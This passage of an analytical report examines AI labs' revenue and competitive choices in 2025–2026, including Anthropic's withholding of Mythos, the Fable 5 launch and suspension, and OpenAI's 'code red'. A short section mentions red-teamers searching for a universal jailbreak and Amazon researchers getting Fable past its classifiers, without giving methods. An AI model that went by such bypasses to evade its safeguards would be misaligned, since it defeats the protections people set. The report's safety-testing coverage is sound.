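Losing a fifth of sales within four weeks would be extraordinary, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from subscriptions and from companies that have built their systems around Claude. Even that loss, combined with the price cuts, leaves growth at less than half of what it was in the spring.

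Other rivals had more time to take business from Anthropic, as Kimi K3, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 all came out in July. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol on 21 August, which made Codex, the main competitor to Claude Code, cheaper for developers who pay by the token, but only 41 days of the quarter were left. Sacra notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter in mid-August while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, though that ranking favours cheap models.

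### Price cuts, unpopular models and the summer

Anthropic gives a figure for only one cause, the $600 million for "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That accounts for about two-fifths of the missing $1.42 billion. The true effect was probably smaller, because some customers used more tokens when the price fell, and Anthropic would have lost that extra use if it had charged more.

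List prices also understate what some customers paid. *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out that models from Claude 4.7 onwards divide the same text into about 30% more tokens than older models do. Customers who moved from an older model at the same price per token would pay about 30% more to have the same document read, which may have encouraged some of them to look for savings.

Complaints about Claude itself come closest to supporting the claim that Anthropic fell behind. Mowshowitz says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. But Opus 4.7 was on sale in the spring, during Anthropic's fastest-growing quarter, and Ramp's and Vantage's customers spent more on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 than on any other models in July and August. Users may have complained but kept paying. They may also have started planning a switch that takes months to show up in revenue, which would fit what PitchBook says about integration.

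The data-retention terms on Fable 5 could have held back its sales, as Ramp's economist also thought. They can't have reduced revenue below the second quarter's level, because Fable was on sale for only a few days in that quarter. If Fable had sold twice as much without those terms, and all the extra work had come from Opus, which costs half as much, revenue would have been about 6% higher and growth would have been 55%. This estimate uses Ramp's figures, which may not hold for all of Anthropic's customers.

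A summer lull is plausible but hard to check, because Anthropic has been this large for only one summer. Spending by Ramp's heaviest spenders dipped in August and recovered in October. A summer lull could explain this, but so could the launch of Astra between those months, since Ramp counts spending on every lab.

Sacra's figures suggest that spending by Anthropic's five largest customers grew much more slowly in the third quarter than spending by its other customers. The top five brought in about 25% of revenue over nine months but only 21% in the third quarter, when other customers brought in 79%. If the top five were the same companies throughout, their share in the first half must have been about 29%. Assuming it was 29% in both of the first two quarters, their spending rose around 6%, from about $3.4 billion in the second quarter to $3.6 billion in the third, while everyone else's rose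 by 64%.

Rounding alone could move that 6% by about eight points in either direction, and the five may not have had the same share in both quarters. Even so, the gap is large. Anthropic's biggest customers seem to have nearly stopped increasing their spending while thousands of smaller ones kept increasing theirs. Very large buyers can negotiate discounts, afford engineers to route easy work to cheaper models, and test a rival's model properly before switching to it. Any of these would slow their spending, but only the last has much to do with which company has the best model.

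Anthropic may also have been short of computing power. It spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, and a company with idle servers would be unlikely to do that. If customers were waiting, any that left for OpenAI would have freed up capacity for others, and Anthropic would have lost little revenue. But its compute and infrastructure costs rose by nearly 80% from the second quarter to the third, far more than its sales. Higher prices and research explain some of this increase, so it is unclear how much capacity for customers grew.

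Astra may have had a larger effect after the quarter ended. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October. That implies growth of about 7% a month from the third quarter's average, half the rate between May and August. Mowshowitz expects that growth picked up again in the fourth quarter. Even to match the third quarter's growth of 47%, Anthropic would need revenue of $24.9 billion between October and December, but at 7% a month it would reach only about $21 billion.

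## Anthropic's strongest model off general sale, April to June 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest growth of the year, and for nearly all of those three months the public couldn't buy its strongest model. This is the closest case to a natural experiment on withholding. Withholding the model may have cost Anthropic almost nothing, but the growth figure is weak evidence of that.

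A data leak in March revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that only vetted partners would get it, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which could use the model to fix their systems before attackers had a comparable model. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic later added about 150 more.

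On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the upgrade that Glasswing partners received that day, but has stricter classifiers. Fable's classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and pass anything that looks like hacking, and most questions about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable sessions didn't involve Opus. Three days after the launch, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Fable came back on 1 July.

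| Dates in 2026 | Days | Who could use a model of this class |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 April | 6 | Anthropic had not yet announced one |
| 7 April–8 June | 63 | Vetted partners |
| 9–12 June | 4 | Anyone, through Fable 5 |
| 13–30 June | 18 | Nobody could use Fable 5; some US organisations regained Mythos 5 from 26 June |

Partners could reach Mythos Preview through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own API, so Anthropic was limiting who could send requests rather than keeping the weights in a single sealed facility like the one described earlier. It could therefore start selling the model as soon as it trusted its classifiers. A lab that fears theft couldn't do the same, because classifiers don't protect the weights, and it would probably have to withhold its model for longer than nine weeks.

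### Growth before, during and after

Anthropic's announced run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion on 6 April and over $47 billion in May, according to figures collected by Willison (2026). PitchBook gives $14 billion for February. The run rate reportedly exceeded $65 billion at the end of July (Axios, 2026).

| Period | Run-rate revenue | Average growth per month | Anthropic's strongest model |
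|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to 12 February | $9 billion to $14 billion | 37% | Not announced |
| 12 February to 6 April | $14 billion to $30 billion | 55% | Not announced |
| 6 April to mid-May | $30 billion to $47 billion | 42% | Vetted partners only |
| Mid-May to end of July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 14% | On general sale for 35 of 77 days |

(Anthropic said only that it had passed $47 billion "earlier this month" on 28 May, so the 42% could be anything from about 31% to 73%.)

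Anthropic was growing quickly before it had Mythos to withhold, and its later slowdown seems to have had little to do with which model was on sale. The third row therefore doesn't show that withholding the model is harmless, nor does the fourth show that selling it did harm.

About two-fifths of the second quarter's increase in revenue also came from growth before the quarter began. If Anthropic's sales had stayed at $30 billion a year from April to June, its revenue for the quarter would have been $7.5 billion, 59% more than in the first quarter.

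The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown if it had sold the model. Suppose it had sold a model like Fable for those 63 days, and buyers would otherwise have used the same number of tokens on Opus at half the price. If the model had made up 11.4% of sales, as Fable did among Ramp's customers in July, Anthropic would have earned about $0.5 billion more in the quarter, and its revenue would have grown by 155%. If it had made up a third of sales, as Fable did among Vantage's developers in August, Anthropic would have earned $1.6 billion more, and its revenue would have grown by 178%.

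Sales did not collapse in the quarter, but keeping the strongest model off general sale could still have reduced revenue by 5% or even 10%. Revenue grew 144%, and it might have grown 155% with the model on general sale. Even Anthropic couldn't have detected a difference of that size from its own forecast, which revenue beat by 6%.

### What Anthropic was selling instead

Anthropic still sold its Opus models and kept improving them. Opus 4.6 was the best model on general sale when Anthropic announced Mythos. Opus 4.7 followed in the spring, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Raises $65 Billion at Nearly $1 Trillion Valuation* dates Opus 4.8 to late May. OpenAI's best model for most of this period was GPT-5.5, which developers could buy from 24 April.

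On SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult programming work, Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). PitchBook puts Anthropic's next model down, Opus 4.8, at 69.2% and its main rival, GPT-5.5, at 58.6%. Opus 4.8 was therefore about 11 points behind Fable 5 and about 11 points ahead of GPT-5.5. A customer who wanted the best programming model on the market would have bought from Anthropic whether or not Fable 5 was on sale.

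The lead was smaller outside programming. *Model Buzz Roundup* (2026), a developer's blog post, gives Fable 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's broader index, about five points above GPT-5.5 and a few above Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was therefore only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, and it was on sale for only about the last twelve days of the voluntary withholding. Before that, customers were comparing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7, which many of them disliked.

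VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* reports that 34.4% of the American businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in April, putting it ahead of OpenAI for the first time. Ramp's figure for July, the month Fable returned, is 43.5%, up 1.1 points from June. If Ramp counted the same way throughout, Anthropic gained eight points in the two months to June, while its strongest model was almost entirely off the market.

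OpenAI's share of businesses grew by only 0.3% in the twelve months to April, and Hammond describes its revenue as sluggish until GPT-5.6 came out in July, after which it rose by 35% in about half a quarter. In April, a lab in Anthropic's position could expect to lose few customers, because they had nothing better to switch to. Withholding its strongest model for the same nine weeks could have cost Anthropic much more if customers had been able to switch to GPT-5.6, which Willison (2026) considers clearly in the same class as Fable and Mythos.

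Anthropic would still have lost the jobs that no other model could do. The payments company Stripe, an early customer, told Anthropic that Fable had converted a 50-million-line code base in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. If Opus couldn't do that work, nobody paid Anthropic for it in April and May. Some of those customers presumably waited and paid in July, so Anthropic didn't lose all of that revenue.

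### Full servers

A company loses less revenue by withholding a model when it is short of chips, and Anthropic clearly was. Anthropic says in its prospectus, as Franzen reports, that it has at times wanted more computing than cloud providers would supply. When Anthropic (2026) announced its $65 billion funding round in May, it also listed new deals with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX to keep up with what it called historic demand.

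Even so, withholding Mythos cost Anthropic nothing only if a Mythos token took at least five times as much computing as an Opus token, because its price was five times as high. At the price Anthropic later chose for Fable, which was twice the Opus price, a Mythos token would have had to take at least twice as much computing.

Outsiders don't know how much computing either model takes, but Anthropic's launch of Fable gives a hint. Subscribers were due to pay extra for it after two weeks because capacity was uncertain, while API customers, who pay for every token, could use it fully from the first day. This suggests Anthropic thought Fable was a good enough use of scarce chips at $10/$50, but not at a flat monthly fee. If so, Anthropic was giving up some revenue by not selling the model earlier, though perhaps less in April, before the new capacity arrived.

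Anthropic could also have run Mythos for its own researchers, or trained its next model, on whatever chips it freed by not serving Mythos to the public. Neither use would appear in the quarter's revenue.

### Claude Code, publicity and the partners' bills

SiliconANGLE (2026) names Claude Code as one of the main contributors to Anthropic's growth, and FutureSearch points out that Claude Code ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, so it was bringing in new business without Mythos. It's hard to say how much of the growth Claude Code explains. PitchBook credits it with $2.5 billion of annual revenue "and growing", about 5% of the $47 billion total. The $2.5 billion figure may be out of date, and it excludes revenue from companies such as Cursor that build their own programming tools on Claude.

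Mythos may have helped Anthropic sell its other models. In early June The Next Web attributed some of Anthropic's recent growth to Mythos, saying the model had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and become the most discussed AI capability in corporate security. This would be halo revenue, from customers who bought Opus because they were impressed by a model they couldn't buy. That's plausible, but The Next Web offers no evidence that anyone bought Opus for this reason, and the publicity can't explain the jump from $14 billion to $30 billion, which came before Anthropic announced Mythos.

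The prestige of the withheld model seems to have helped Anthropic with investors, at least. Seven weeks after Anthropic began withholding it from general sale, they valued the company at $965 billion, more than OpenAI. They had plenty of other reasons for that valuation, but the lack of a general release evidently didn't deter them.

Customers also had reason to expect a short wait. WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access*, a guide for companies written before Fable's launch, notes that Anthropic had signalled wider access "in the coming weeks". Few firms would change supplier over a model they expected to buy by the summer. They might have started looking elsewhere if Anthropic had said it would never sell Mythos, so a lab that plans to withhold its models permanently can't count on the same patience.

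The partners probably paid too little to noticeably affect Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, $100 million buys about 2 trillion input tokens and 400 billion output tokens, if customers use five times as much input as output. Anthropic hasn't published what partners spent beyond the credits. To bring in even 1% of the quarter's revenue, about 200 organisations would have had to spend an average of nearly $600,000 each beyond the credits.

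The launch partners mattered more as customers for everything else Anthropic sold. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which were launch partners. So Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public while giving it to three companies it relies on for sales. A lab with a sealed model might not be able to do this.

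### Why Anthropic released the model in June

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had changed course. In April the company said that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, and less than three months later it released a Mythos-level model to the public.

Anthropic's own explanation is that the safeguards had improved. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management there, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in them. There is a fair amount to support this. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it could prevent misuse. It doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, and outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal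 jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, without finding one. (Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.)

The safeguards explain how Anthropic could release Fable, but not why it hurried. It launched with classifiers it knew would block many harmless requests, and said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A company under no pressure could have spent the summer making the classifiers more precise. The reason Anthropic gives is that it wants to bring advanced AI to as many people as possible, quickly and safely.

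Competition is the obvious alternative explanation, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. No rival was selling a better model on 9 June, and GPT-5.5 had been out for six weeks without much effect on Anthropic's sales. If a rival's release prompted Anthropic to act, it must have been one Anthropic expected. GPT-5.6 reached the general public in July, and Anthropic may well have guessed something like it was close. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) predicts that more models with powerful hacking abilities will appear "in the coming months". But Anthropic wrote that three weeks after the launch, while arguing for shared industry standards, and didn't give it as a reason for releasing Fable.

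Others pointed to the planned sale of shares. Anthropic filed its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June and released Fable on 9 June, the day after OpenAI filed its own. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* described the release as coming days before a potential record share offering. But Anthropic didn't price its shares until 18 November, so it would have had time to launch a new flagship later in the summer and still show investors the results.

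Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive. Extra chips, the share sale and the expectation of GPT-5.6 all made June a good time to release the model, and executives don't always disclose their deciding reason. But the only reasons on record are better safeguards and a wish for wide access, so anyone who cites this case as proof that competition forces labs to sell their best models is guessing at Anthropic's motives.

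### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic chose when to withhold Mythos, and it may have been willing to do so partly because its lead meant it would lose little by doing so. The export order is better evidence in one respect, because Anthropic didn't choose it.

Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

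Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its classifiers. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models.

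The easiest replacement was Opus 4.8, which Fable's users already knew because Fable passed blocked requests to it. Some developers chose other models. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, by the programming-tool maker Kilo, reports that MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model, became the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter after the withdrawal. Kilo was recommending M3 at the time and doesn't give M3's earlier rank, so we can't tell how many of those users had been planning to use Fable.

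Fable's users couldn't switch to an equally good model at OpenAI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. For part of June, both leading labs had a stronger model than the ones they could sell. This probably limited Anthropic's losses from customers switching, and a lab that was the only one withholding its best model wouldn't have that protection.

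There are signs that Anthropic lost some business. Hammond writes that its revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, an analysis of payments on Slash's cards, reports that Anthropic "retook the lead from OpenAI" in July, so it must have been behind in June. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway also dipped in June and recovered in July. Each of these signs could have another cause, but they come from different groups of customers and all fall in June.

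Hammond gives no figure for the hit, but Anthropic's sales give a rough idea of how big it could have been. If sales rose steadily from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of April to $47 billion in mid-May, they must have averaged about $54 billion a year after that for the quarter to reach $11.56 billion. If the $47 billion was based on the previous month's sales, the average would be closer to $50 billion. So revenue probably kept rising through June, but more slowly.

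Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of $54 billion a year, or about $2.7 billion over the 18 days. Assuming Fable would otherwise have had the same share of sales as it did among Ramp's customers in July, Anthropic lost about $160 million if all of Fable's users moved to Opus, and about $340 million if they all stopped or went to a rival. That is 4% to 8% of June's revenue. For a company growing by around 14% a month, such a loss would be noticeable in June but barely show in the quarterly total. The estimate may be too high, because many people used Fable in June through a subscription they had already paid for.

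The order may have worried investors more than customers. FutureSearch reran its forecasts six days after the withdrawal and kept its May 2027 estimate of Anthropic's annual revenue at $93 billion. It lowered the chance that Anthropic would sell shares by then from about 88% to 78%, mainly because Anthropic would have to disclose in its prospectus that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. These are one forecaster's judgements, but it's reasonable to expect investors to care more about a model the lab isn't allowed to sell than about one it has chosen to withhold.

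### Back on sale in July

Use of Fable on Vercel's gateway recovered almost at once, mostly because of new teams. The 18-day interruption doesn't seem to have put many people off, but it was short, and most of Fable's potential users had never had a chance to depend on it. A company that had spent six months building its products around Fable might have reacted differently.

The model was slightly worse when it returned. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would block harmless programming requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints within days that the model's performance had declined.

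Competition more visibly affected how Anthropic sold Fable than whether it did. When the model returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they were supposed to pay extra. Anthropic postponed the date more than once, finally to 19 July. It then made Fable a permanent part of its Max and Team Premium plans, again for up to half of the allowance. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this decision to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps Kimi K3, and argues that few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model.

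Anthropic didn't give that reason, and it had said from the start that it would restore Fable to subscriptions when it had the capacity. But the chip shortage probably hadn't ended by mid-July, and Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up capacity. Subscribers on the $20 plan still had to pay extra for Fable, but got a one-time $100 credit towards it.

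## Gemini 3 and OpenAI's hurried answer in late 2025

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether competition hurried the release of Fable 5. OpenAI's reaction to Google six months earlier is much better documented, because Sam Altman told all staff in a memo that ChatGPT was under threat, and reporters soon learned what it said.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and put it into Google Search the same day for paying subscribers. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had upstaged earlier Google launches but not this one. Many people had found GPT-5 underwhelming in August, and GPT-5.1, released the week before Gemini 3, was a modest update with a choice of eight personalities. Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on industry tests, and Google's share price rose sharply.

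### What the memo ordered

Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December. He asked staff in a memo to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable, easier to personalise and willing to answer a wider range of questions, according to *OpenAI's Altman declares 'code red' to better ChatGPT* (Jin, 2025). Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a ranking based on which of two models' answers people prefer.

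To free up people and computing power, OpenAI postponed other work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) lists advertising and autonomous agents, and Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) adds Pulse, a daily news digest. Altman wanted to pause side projects, including the video generator Sora, for eight weeks, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025).

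Most of these instructions had little to do with releasing a stronger model. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the code red covered ChatGPT as a product, not only the models behind it.

The pause also delayed revenue from advertising and shopping, which Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, describe as major sources of revenue that OpenAI was counting on. ChatGPT was on course to bring in nearly $10 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI had signed deals worth $1.4 trillion that it would have to pay for. Altman was apparently willing to delay new income by a couple of months to protect the income OpenAI already had. This shows that OpenAI took the risk of losing customers to rivals seriously, but not how large those losses would have been.

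OpenAI was worried before Gemini 3 came out. ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer, and OpenAI was already at "code orange" in October, when the head of ChatGPT set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's research chief says in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before.

### GPT-5.2 may have come out three weeks early

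The memo promised a new reasoning model for the following week, and Altman said the model was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. On 5 December The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release this model, GPT-5.2, later in the month but had moved the release forward to 9 December (summarised in Sun, 2025). It came out on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal also reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives had overruled some employees who wanted to delay the launch to improve the model.

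OpenAI's executives said it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer and business products, said the extra resources had helped but weren't the reason OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that week. Max Schwarzer, who led the later stages of the model's training, said the team had discussed that week many months before.

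There is some independent support for the claim that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in a panic. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, points out that outside companies, including Shopify and Zoom, had reportedly been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the memo. (The several weeks are also OpenAI's figure, but the testers could have contradicted it.)

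Schwarzer's account is harder to reconcile with The Verge's. Perhaps OpenAI decided in the summer to release the model in the second week of December, let the date slip, and then restored the original date when Google launched. Even if The Verge was completely right, OpenAI released the model at most twenty days sooner, and some customers already had it. The Journal said the employees who objected wanted to make the model better, not that they thought it was unsafe.

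GPT-5.2 did well on the tests OpenAI chose. On GDPval, which compares models with professionals on office work, it matched or beat the professionals 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But the two models tied at 62 on an independent coding index from Artificial Analysis, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

OpenAI also charged 40% more for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. The table shows what a customer would pay for 5 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

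| Model | List price | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $1.25/$10 | $16.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2/$12 | $22.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75/$14 | $22.75 |

If OpenAI had withheld GPT-5.2, its best available model would have been GPT-5.1, which cost about a quarter less than Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 might also have remained competitive among programmers. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, nearly 5 points more than GPT-5.1 and over 12 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, which puts GPT-5.1 about 7 points ahead of Gemini. This is consistent with an OpenAI employee telling Kahn and colleagues that staff thought Gemini 3 was good but didn't expect large numbers of developers to leave suddenly.

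A former OpenAI researcher was much gloomier, and said OpenAI's API business would basically be dead if Google overtook it in raw performance. Public scores showed Google ahead on many tests but not all, and the API business survived. However, three weeks is too short to test the prediction.

### ChatGPT's traffic kept falling in December

The analytics firm Similarweb counts visits to each company's chatbot website. The table combines its totals for October and November, which Kahn and colleagues report, with the later changes from *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026).

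| Month | Visits to ChatGPT | Visits to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 6.0 billion | 1.18 billion |
| November 2025 | 5.84 billion | 1.35 billion |
| December 2025 | 5.52 billion | 1.73 billion |
| January 2026 | above December, below October | over 2 billion |

Between October and December, ChatGPT lost about 0.5 billion monthly visits and Gemini gained about 0.55 billion. Some people surely switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, but one in five AI users was using several apps by then, so many may have tried Gemini without giving up ChatGPT. Student holidays could also explain part of ChatGPT's fall in December, although they should have reduced Gemini's visits too.

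GPT-5.2 was available for the last three weeks of December, at first to paying users, but ChatGPT's visits still fell by 5.6% that month, about twice as fast as in November. In early February, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was growing by more than 10% a month again, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026). ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by 27 February, up from a little over 800 million in December. That is roughly 5% a month at most, so either the faster growth was very recent or Altman was using a different measure.

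The recovery is hard to attribute to GPT-5.2 because OpenAI was also making other changes. It released a new image generator on 16 December, planned another large update for late January, and tried throughout the period to make ChatGPT faster and more pleasant to use. People who use the free version for recipes or homework may have noticed these changes more than GPT-5.2's higher score on office work.

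Altman soon said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's figures less than feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, though a chief executive has every reason to say this on launch day. Bloomberg (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in April that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI was still struggling with subscribers who cancelled as Gemini became more popular. OpenAI had also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, but the Journal linked those misses to Anthropic's gains in coding and business, not to Google's gains.

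No public counts of paying subscribers exist for the weeks before and after Gemini 3. As a rough guide, $10 billion a year is about $830 million a month, and OpenAI would have lost about $47 million of that if revenue had fallen in proportion to visits in December. The real loss was probably smaller at first, because most visitors pay nothing and people who have just paid for a month tend to use it. It could have grown much larger if visits had kept falling, and Altman couldn't know in early December that the decline would stop.

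ChatGPT's drop in market share overstates how much Google contributed to its troubles. According to the app tracker Apptopia, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Gemini gained 10.5 points, but Grok gained 13.6, and Gemini 3 was available for only about the last two months of that period. Market share figures also vary by source. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports a different set of figures, in which ChatGPT first fell below half in mid-2026.

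### A better model or a billion Android phones?

Google could put Gemini in front of people who weren't looking for a chatbot, because it had nine products with more than a billion users each, including Gmail, Chrome and YouTube. Ajay Agrawal, an economist who studies AI, told Kahn and colleagues that people were moving to Gemini partly because they found it built into everything they used. If he was right, some of ChatGPT's losses had little to do with model quality, and OpenAI couldn't have prevented them by releasing a better model.

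One way to separate the two effects is to compare the Gemini app's growth before and after Gemini 3 came out in November. Gemini already came with Android phones before then. The app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and then to 750 million by the next quarterly report, so it added twice as many users in the quarter before the new model as in the quarter after it.

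Similarweb's count of visits to Gemini rose by about 70% between October and January, while the number of app users rose by only 15%. The visit count excludes mobile apps, so Android can't explain much of that increase. People who already knew Gemini seem to have begun using it more, as we would expect if the product had improved.

Google's growth may have come from image generation rather than from the improvement that worried OpenAI's researchers. Within days of releasing Gemini 3, Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator built on it, and its pictures spread widely on social media. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called Gemini 3 a "positive driver" of growth, but nobody has published figures that separate users who came for better answers from those who came to make pictures.

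Gemini's share of visits to AI chatbot sites stopped rising during 2026, despite Google's distribution. It rose from 13.6% in October 2025 to about 27.8% in May 2026, then fell to 24.2% in October 2026, according to Similarweb figures in a Taiwanese news report, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026). Claude's share rose from 2.3% to 11.5% over the full year without a phone operating system or a search engine to promote it. But Gemini kept growing outside the site visits that Similarweb counted, and its app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

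Google would therefore probably lose less revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic if it withheld its strongest model. Someone who uses Gemini because it is already in their email won't check whether it is the best available. OpenAI has similar but weaker protection because its users are in the habit of using ChatGPT. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in July 2026 and 1.2 billion by November, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026), even though rivals had the better model for parts of that year.

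### After DeepSeek R1

OpenAI had reacted to a rival in a similar way in January 2025. A week after DeepSeek released its cheap reasoning model R1, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. But the company had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so the launch is poor evidence that R1 changed the date.

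OpenAI had shown test results for the larger o3 in December 2024 and suggested that it would follow soon after o3-mini. On 2 February 2025, subscribers to the $200 plan got Deep Research, a tool that used a version of o3 to write reports from web sources. Developers couldn't buy o3 itself until 16 April, almost three months after R1. So R1 may have led OpenAI to release some products sooner, but it didn't lead to a quick release of OpenAI's best model. R1 competed mainly on price, and a small, cheap model was a more direct answer to it than o3 would have been.

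### The mathematics model that stayed in the lab

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Altman said OpenAI didn't plan to sell that level of ability for many months. Acharya and Delaney recount that OpenAI held this model back when it launched GPT-5 in August.

Google reached gold with a version of Gemini Deep Think and was nearly as cautious about releasing it. It gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians, and on 1 August it sold subscribers a faster version that reached only bronze standard in Google's own tests. The public got a model with comparable ability on 27 November 2025, when DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that also scored gold on the 2025 problems. The release came four months after OpenAI announced its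 result and four days before Altman declared the code red.

If competition forces labs to release their strongest models, December 2025 was a likely time for it to happen. Google led the general rankings, and a free model could match OpenAI's most famous result from an unreleased model. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.2, which *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes as the company's most capable series yet for professional work. It solved 40.3% of the easier FrontierMath problems, compared with 31.0% for GPT-5.1. But Aidan Clark, who led its training, declined to say exactly which methods had improved it, so outsiders can't tell how much it owed to the olympiad model.

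OpenAI may also have had less to hold back than the olympiad result suggests. A model that excels at proofs can still be too slow or too expensive for ordinary customers, few of whom would pay for olympiad mathematics. Kahn and colleagues mention rumours that several of OpenAI's large training runs in 2025 had failed to improve on earlier models. If the rumours were true, GPT-5.2 could have been the best general model OpenAI had.

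Reporters disagreed at the time about whether OpenAI was holding back a better model than GPT-5.2. VentureBeat mentioned reports of a more fundamental advance, code-named Garlic, due in early 2026, which would mean that OpenAI had released the lesser model first. Kahn reports that Garlic was the code name for GPT-5.2 itself. Kahn's account is more likely, since Altman posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic the day before the launch.

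Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a clearer example from 2026, because the model was finished and Anthropic still kept it off general sale for six and a half weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. But Opus kept Anthropic ahead in programming, whereas OpenAI's models trailed Gemini 3 on many tests, so OpenAI hurried its response.

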